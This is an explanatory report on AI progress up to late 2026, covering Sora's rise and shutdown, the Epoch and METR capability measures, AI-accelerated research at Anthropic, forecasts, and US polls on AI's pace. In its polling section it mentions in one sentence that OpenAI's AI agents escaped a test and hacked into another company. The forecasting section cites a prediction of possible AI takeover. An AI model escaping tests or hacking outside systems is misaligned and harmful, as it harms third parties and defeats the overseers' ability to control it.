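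OpenAI's comparison of Sora to GPT-1 was modest. In 2024, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee told his followers that Sora felt like "another ChatGPT/DALL-E moment", Fortune reported. The GPT-1 comparison also made the progress since then look bigger.

OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018 and finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022, about three and a half years later. Sora 2 came out 19 months after the Sora preview. If Sora is comparable to GPT-1 and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, video made the same progress in less than half the time.

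But the result depends on treating Sora as the start. GPT-1 was an early research model that few people outside the field noticed, and by that standard Google's *Video Diffusion Models* of April 2022 is a closer match. Video took almost three and a half years to get from that paper to Sora 2, about as long as language took. OpenAI has a better case if "GPT-1 moment" means early evidence that a larger training run brings new abilities, since the team says Sora learned to keep track of objects from larger training runs. No common scale measures progress in both chat and video, and OpenAI made the comparison while launching a product.

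Another problem with the GPT-3.5 label is that Sora 2 had close rivals from the start. Google had released a model that generated video with sound four months earlier. By 30 November 2025, Gen-4.5, Veo 3 and Kling 2.5 all ranked above Sora 2 Pro in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video comparison. The leader was only 41 points ahead of Sora 2 Pro, so it would be expected to win 56% of matchups between the two.

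### Why OpenAI shut Sora down

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, less than six months after releasing Sora 2. The website and app closed on 26 April, and the API, which let other companies build Sora into their products, closed on 24 September (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reports that OpenAI first said goodbye to "Sora" and then changed the wording to "Sora app". The change suggested that the underlying model might survive as part of ChatGPT. But PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had told staff OpenAI was closing all products that used its video models, and that ChatGPT would not support video either. A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told the company to stop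 being distracted by "side quests". OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing and wanted to concentrate on business customers and coding tools.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blamed a "lack of compute" for the company's exit from video. She told CNBC that OpenAI often held back models and features for the same reason, and that the exit was "not a 'never'". OpenAI kept the research team and moved it to simulating the physical world for robotics.

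Weak demand must also have mattered. The app had topped Apple's chart and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The press estimated that the service had about a million users worldwide at its peak and later fewer than 500,000, and that it cost about $1 million a day to run. If those figures are right, each remaining user cost OpenAI at least $2 a day. The compute shortage and the weak demand are one explanation, since OpenAI would probably have found the computing power for a fast-growing service. The Decoder also cited copyright pressure and Chinese models that performed better and cost less.

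The closure also ended a deal with Disney. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for three years so that people could use them in videos. The News International's *OpenAI drops Sora as strategy shift derails Disney partnership* reports that OpenAI announced the closure 30 minutes after a joint meeting with Disney, whose team was shocked. The companies had never completed the deal, and no money had changed hands. Disney said publicly that it respected the decision and would keep working with AI companies.

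Sora may yet return in another company's product. On 12 October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers and wants to build software on Sora. The start-up's founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, and Bill Peebles, who led Sora's research. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. But the start-up would get enough access to customise Sora substantially. The report relied on a single unnamed source. In mid-November, OpenAI still described Sora as "no longer available".

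ByteDance, Google and MiniMax all released stronger video models in the months after the shutdown, so it is poor evidence that the technology had stalled. It does suggest that people won't necessarily adopt whatever AI can do, since OpenAI gave up one of the world's best-known video models and a hit app within seven months of the app's launch.

### AI video in films

At Sora's release in December 2024, an OpenAI employee warned that anyone who expected to click a button and get a feature film had "the wrong expectation" (Malay Mail's *OpenAI releases Sora AI video generator to public* (2024)). Fourteen months later, Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* suggested that Seedance 2.0 could make traditional million-dollar scenes in minutes "for tens of dollars". It based this on samples that influencers had posted, which may have been cherry-picked, as OpenAI's first Sora clips may have been.

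Generating the video is cheap. At about $9 a minute, 90 minutes of Seedance 2.0 would cost roughly $800. Clips are limited to 15 seconds, so a film of that length would need at least 360 of them, and 20 attempts at each would bring the total to about $16,000, which is tiny for a feature film. That doesn't include the work of writing the film, choosing among 7,200 takes, and making the same character look and sound right in all 360 clips.

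Film companies have started to use these tools alongside older methods. In June 2026, Utopai Studios announced *Half Moon*, an animated feature by the South Korean filmmaker Hyo-joo Yang that combines traditional animation with AI video. Production was under way in Germany by September. Some filmmakers now trust AI video enough to plan a feature around it, but it is too early to tell whether audiences will accept the result or how much work the AI saved.

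## How fast are AI systems improving overall, and did forecasters expect it?

GPT-4 held the top score on one widely used index of AI ability for most of the time between ChatGPT and Sora. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no language model beat it until two weeks after the Sora preview. Progress on the index then sped up from about April 2024.

The index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produces another common measure, the length of task that a system can complete. The two measures have different weaknesses but show fairly similar rates of improvement.

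### Many tests, one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI. The best models eventually get almost all of them right, and the benchmark can then no longer show which model is better, so a single benchmark can track progress for only part of AI's history.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining more than 50 benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single general ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. The model's expected score is

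score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score half the marks. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. This lets it compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were run on.

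A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch set the scale by giving 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The index has the same flaws as the benchmarks it uses. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch runs its own tests and adds results from independent leaderboards. A specialised model can score low even if it excels at its speciality. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new data.

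### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, according to Epoch AI. The top score therefore did not change for 338 of the 442 days between ChatGPT's release and Sora's preview.

That period seemed fast because companies kept releasing new products and new kinds of media, especially video. But by this measure, the best language model publicly available in February 2024 was still the one from March 2023.

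The index measures only language models, so it leaves out video, which improved enormously in those months. It also can't show how big a step GPT-4 was, because Epoch doesn't publish scores for models from before 2023, though the bar exam results suggest it was a big one. The index counts only models that Epoch could score, so OpenAI may well have had a better unreleased model. The best score on record stood still, but companies behind OpenAI were catching up.

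Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024. Since then the top score has risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. Part of the difference comes from placing the break right after the long period when GPT-4 held the top score. But the faster rate has lasted, with the top score rising from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. By Epoch's dating, language models had not yet accelerated in February 2024, when some people decided that AI was speeding up.

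### More new leaders, smaller steps

After GPT-4, the lead changed hands much more often. Epoch counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest in that period, for 98 days.

The frequency of releases doesn't measure how much each model improves on the last, so progress wasn't necessarily seven times as fast just because seven weeks is about a seventh of the time GPT-4 led. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points.

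Some steps were much smaller. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against 150.0. Epoch's confidence interval for each score spans nine or ten points, so the index can't show which model was better. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader and says that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The same rule can leave out a strong release, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 with a score of 161.0 and missed the lead by 0.3 points.

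Competition also makes the lead change more often. If three companies improve at the same rate and release their models at different times, there will be about three times as many new leaders as with one company, but the top score will rise no faster. The slope of the index is therefore much better evidence of how fast the technology is improving than the fact that a new model takes the lead every seven weeks.

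### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

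*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%. The hours refer to human working time. They don't tell us how long the AI took.

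| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January. METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

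The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have been faster since 2024. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In later readings it was about four months, which is also the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four.

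Epoch's index implies about the same rate. When Epoch launched it, five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon, so fifteen points a year would be three doublings, or one every four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more. None took more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). With so few long tasks, a few extra successes can move a strong model's horizon by hours, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

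METR revised the measure on 20 November 2026, adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still growing exponentially.

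Even well below 16 hours, the estimates are imprecise. A METR note on the measure's limitations (2026) gives typical error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. Its author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR also found that using other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

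The doubling time is much less sensitive than the horizons to errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, tested several sources of error in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

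Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, with METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

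The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of the rapid growth in those two years probably reflects the choice of scale. That choice can't explain the growth from one hour to more than ten in the following year, because difficulty rises about as METR assumed for tasks of that length.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's note reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of between two and six minutes for these screen-based tasks.

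Models look weaker still at work that needs judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to apply when nobody can quickly check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often studied how such tests can mislead, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-day job.

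### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, progress could start to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong this feedback would have to be for that to happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining when it would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

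In their model, this happens when

(return to research) × *r* × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

where *r* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Each has roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. They also estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The condition becomes 6.5*r* > 1, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

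Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI to engineers was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The researchers think even 9% is very likely an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate such gains and research depends on more than labour.

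But 9% is an average, and they expect the benefit of each point to grow. If the benefit per point had risen steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would have reached about 17% by the end, just above the threshold. This is only an illustration, and it accepts the fourfold figure, but it shows how small the calculation's margin is. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

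Seven weeks later, METR published the best outside evidence so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to employees, training data, and results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that is right, Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without using AI.

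In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. But outsiders can't check the strongest evidence for a claim that would interest investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

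A doubling in speed also differs from the self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and rarely did it alone, and the company's computing power was still growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

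### The sceptics' reply

The acceleration is hard to see in public models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, but he acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.) The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

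Another explanation, from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that much of Anthropic's faster progress may have been catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Both claims could be right if Anthropic spent the extra money on staff or data.

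Naam's main complaint is that benchmarks make AI look far more useful than it is. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, performed on real research work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the agents could manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from Epoch's index and METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. METR had expected a gap of at most about tenfold, because specialists often finish tasks in their field much faster than the people METR timed.

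Naam is right that AI systems are less capable than the benchmarks suggest, and METR's finding on judgement supports him. He is less convincing when he says that they are also improving much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. He bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows clear improvement on longer tasks. In March, agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours.

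In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that low success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. If it had doubled every four months, it would have grown to 3.4 times its March level, but we can't tell from these figures whether it grew that much. OpenAI produced the estimates itself, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

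AI agents have improved at long tasks, but they still fail at most of them and reliably complete only short ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February that coding agents could reliably do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

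### What did forecasters expect?

The clearest early prediction about the quality of AI video was Jeong Joon Park's view that photorealistic video was far off, which proved too cautious when Sora was previewed seven months later. But the OpenAI employee's warning against expecting a feature film at the click of a button still holds after nearly two years. Two predictions are too few to judge how well the field as a whole forecast progress.

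AI systems improved faster than METR's 2025 trend predicted. In its paper, METR estimated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to about five hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in between, but the gap is large. METR had warned in the paper that the trend might be speeding up.

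*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted some advances too early and others too late. According to Naam, it predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, which hasn't happened. Mowshowitz says research speed doubled several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Companies seem to have benefited greatly from AI as an assistant before it could work alone for long, so a forecast of how long it can work alone may be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

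Several close observers expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while the low end of METR's interval for Anthropic's index is 1.5. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in prediction contests, gave it an 8% chance. That 8% now looks low, although Anthropic's doubling is on a different measure and at one company.

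The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Yet forecasters on the public site Metaculus had moved their dates for general AI later. In July 2026 they expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and one meeting a more demanding definition in October 2032.

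These forecasts are compatible, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think a general system is years away if the remaining obstacles are things the benchmarks don't test. METR's results on judgement partly support that view. Experts have already been shown to have underestimated benchmark progress, but predictions for 2032 can't be checked yet.

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to shorten their timelines in November 2026. The AI Futures Project published an update, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He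 also thinks many of the new forecasts correct old mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

Bengio and colleagues had been more cautious in February, when they considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more testable forecast in May 2026, when he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Christiano's period of risk ends sooner, in November 2027.

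## Why do most people say AI is moving too fast?

In six American polls from 2026, between 59% and 71% of people said AI was moving too fast, and no more than 8% said it was moving too slowly. Most people know AI from chatbots, work and the news, so few respondents were probably thinking of capability indexes or time horizons. "Too fast" could be a judgement about speed or just a way of saying that they don't like where AI is going.

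### What the pollsters asked

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey in which 16% of respondents weren't sure whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January about the use of AI in the United States, 59% said "too fast", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

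YouGov (2026) polled adult citizens for The Economist in early May, and asked similar questions about three weeks later and again in July. The latest of the six polls is from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) gives that poll's results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Dates in 2026 | Poll | People polled | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, leaving out the unsure |
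|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Fox News | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| 17–23 February | Pew | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 1,559 adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

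Much of the variation depends on whether people could say they weren't sure. YouGov's three answers in early May add up to 100%, so it apparently didn't offer that option. In the next poll, about 12% of people gave none of the three answers. "Too fast" fell from 71% to 65%, but "about right" fell as well, and the share saying "too fast" rose slightly among people who gave one of the three answers. Leaving out people who didn't give one of the answers also raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75%, the highest of the six.

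Fox News and AP-NORC still have lower figures after this adjustment. Both asked about AI in the United States, and both found more people who thought it was moving too slowly. Perhaps naming the country made some respondents think about competition with China. Fox News also polled only registered voters and asked about the use of AI, and someone can think companies are developing AI too fast without thinking people are using it too fast. We can't separate these effects without a poll that uses both wordings with similar groups of people. Differences of two or three points may be chance, since the margins of error are around three points.

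### Is the feeling new?

The best evidence of a trend would be the same pace question asked every year, but Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Pew has asked a broader question since 2021, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned:

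| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise in the share of worried adults came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT's sudden popularity is the obvious explanation, although the timing doesn't prove it. The preview of Sora in February 2024 made no visible difference. The share was 52% in the last survey before it and 51% in the next.

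Other polls show larger shifts in opinion. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier.

The share of people who say AI is moving too fast, however, barely changed during 2026. It was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's late September poll. Between the two polls, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Those events may have changed few minds about pace, or the polls' different wording may hide a change.

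### Surprise, jobs and fakes

A well-known version of the complaint appeared in The New York Times in March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin objected that companies were bringing such systems into billions of lives faster than cultures could safely absorb them. They pointed out that drug companies must test medicines before selling them, and they thought society had recognised the harms of social media too late.

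They objected that people were adopting AI faster than their culture could adapt to it. A model that improves quickly in a laboratory would not strain a culture much until people started using it. Poll respondents have more specific worries.

The pace of AI development has surprised some people. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 51% said it was, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. More people, 63%, told Pew that AI is moving too fast. If both polls are accurate, at least 12% of adults think AI is moving too fast even though its pace did not surprise them. It was reasonable to be surprised, since several specialist forecasters had also expected slower progress.

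Worry about jobs has stronger support. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

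People who fear for jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in general. In YouGov's early May poll, 74% of those who were very worried about jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. Worrying about jobs may make people pessimistic about AI, or people who already dislike AI may expect it to do harm in every area, including jobs.

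Job worries also don't explain the differences between age groups in that poll. Adults under 30 worried more than older people about their families' jobs, yet only 64% of them said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over, who have less to lose at work.

Others no longer trust what they see. In Quinnipiac's poll, 42% had little or no confidence that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, and 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Sacred Heart University polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the November midterm elections. More than seven in ten were concerned about misleading AI-generated political content, and more than half believed they had seen political content made partly with AI, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). Some of what they took for AI may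 have been real. People could worry about fakes at any speed of development, so these figures are stronger evidence of distrust than of a belief that AI is moving too fast.

Fear of extinction seems to matter less, but how many people express it depends heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2023, about three-quarters of Democrats and Republicans agreed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In YouGov's second 2026 poll, only 22% agreed with the much stronger claim that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

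### No say, and nobody to trust

Theusch also said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Polls give only indirect evidence of how many people feel this way. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use chatbots. Many people therefore encounter AI through a search engine, whether or not they would have chosen it.

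King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use. Kate Devlin, who directs the institute behind the study, argued that people need real ways to consent to AI and to opt out. But the people who limited their use did so largely because of privacy and security concerns, which are different from feeling powerless.

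Distrust of the institutions in charge is much better documented. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac found 74% on a similar question. In September, 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

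Fox News reported that about six in ten voters said AI use was moving too fast and, as a separate finding, that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. RealClearPolling combined the two, writing that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Many voters probably do see a connection, but the poll doesn't establish one. Voters also had similar doubts about regulation in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when 39% had confidence in the government's ability, compared with 36% in 2026.

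Political loyalty affects these answers. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Many people seem to have judged the administration in office as much as its ability to understand AI.

Democrats and Republicans split similarly on the pace of AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's first two polls had found gaps of only nine and five points. By September Trump was publicly resisting a slowdown, so people may have answered based on their opinion of him. Even so, more than half of Republicans disagreed with him about the pace.

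### Is "too fast" just another way of saying "bad"?

Expecting AI to do harm doesn't fully explain why most people say it is moving too fast. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative. So at least 23% of adults, more than a third of those who answered "too quickly", thought AI was advancing too quickly without expecting a mainly negative effect.

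YouGov's second poll similarly found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that 65% agreed with a statement by Google's chief executive that AI would open up new ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine. So at least 30% must have held both views.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll of 2,051 adults, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. Many expected AI to lead to medical and scientific discoveries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

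Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country can slow down and stay ahead only if it has a large lead or its rival slows down too. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of other countries.

General dislike still plays a part. YouGov asked in March about AI's effects on society and found that opinions varied greatly with use:

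| Experience of AI | Expect mostly or entirely positive effects | Expect mostly or entirely negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 39% | 26% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 14% | 51% |
| Have seen it used, but never used it | 4% | 62% |
| Have never used it or seen it used | 2% | 60% |

The public has not become fonder of AI as more people have used it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49% did in 2026, about half of them daily. ChatGPT use alone rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Pew changed its questions in 2026, so the exact increase is uncertain, but it is too large to come from the wording alone. Over the same years, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. People who like AI are more likely to use it regularly in the first place, so favorable views among regular users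 don't show that using AI makes people like it.

Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet concern about AI has grown among young adults. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%.

Opinions on pace may be changing in the same way. Polls by Fox News in January and YouGov in May found that older people were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports the reverse in September's AP-NORC poll, with 70% of people under 30 saying so and 60% of people aged 60 and over. These are different polls with fairly small samples in each age group, so the reversal needs confirming.

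In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, so ignorance doesn't explain the worry. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited about AI.

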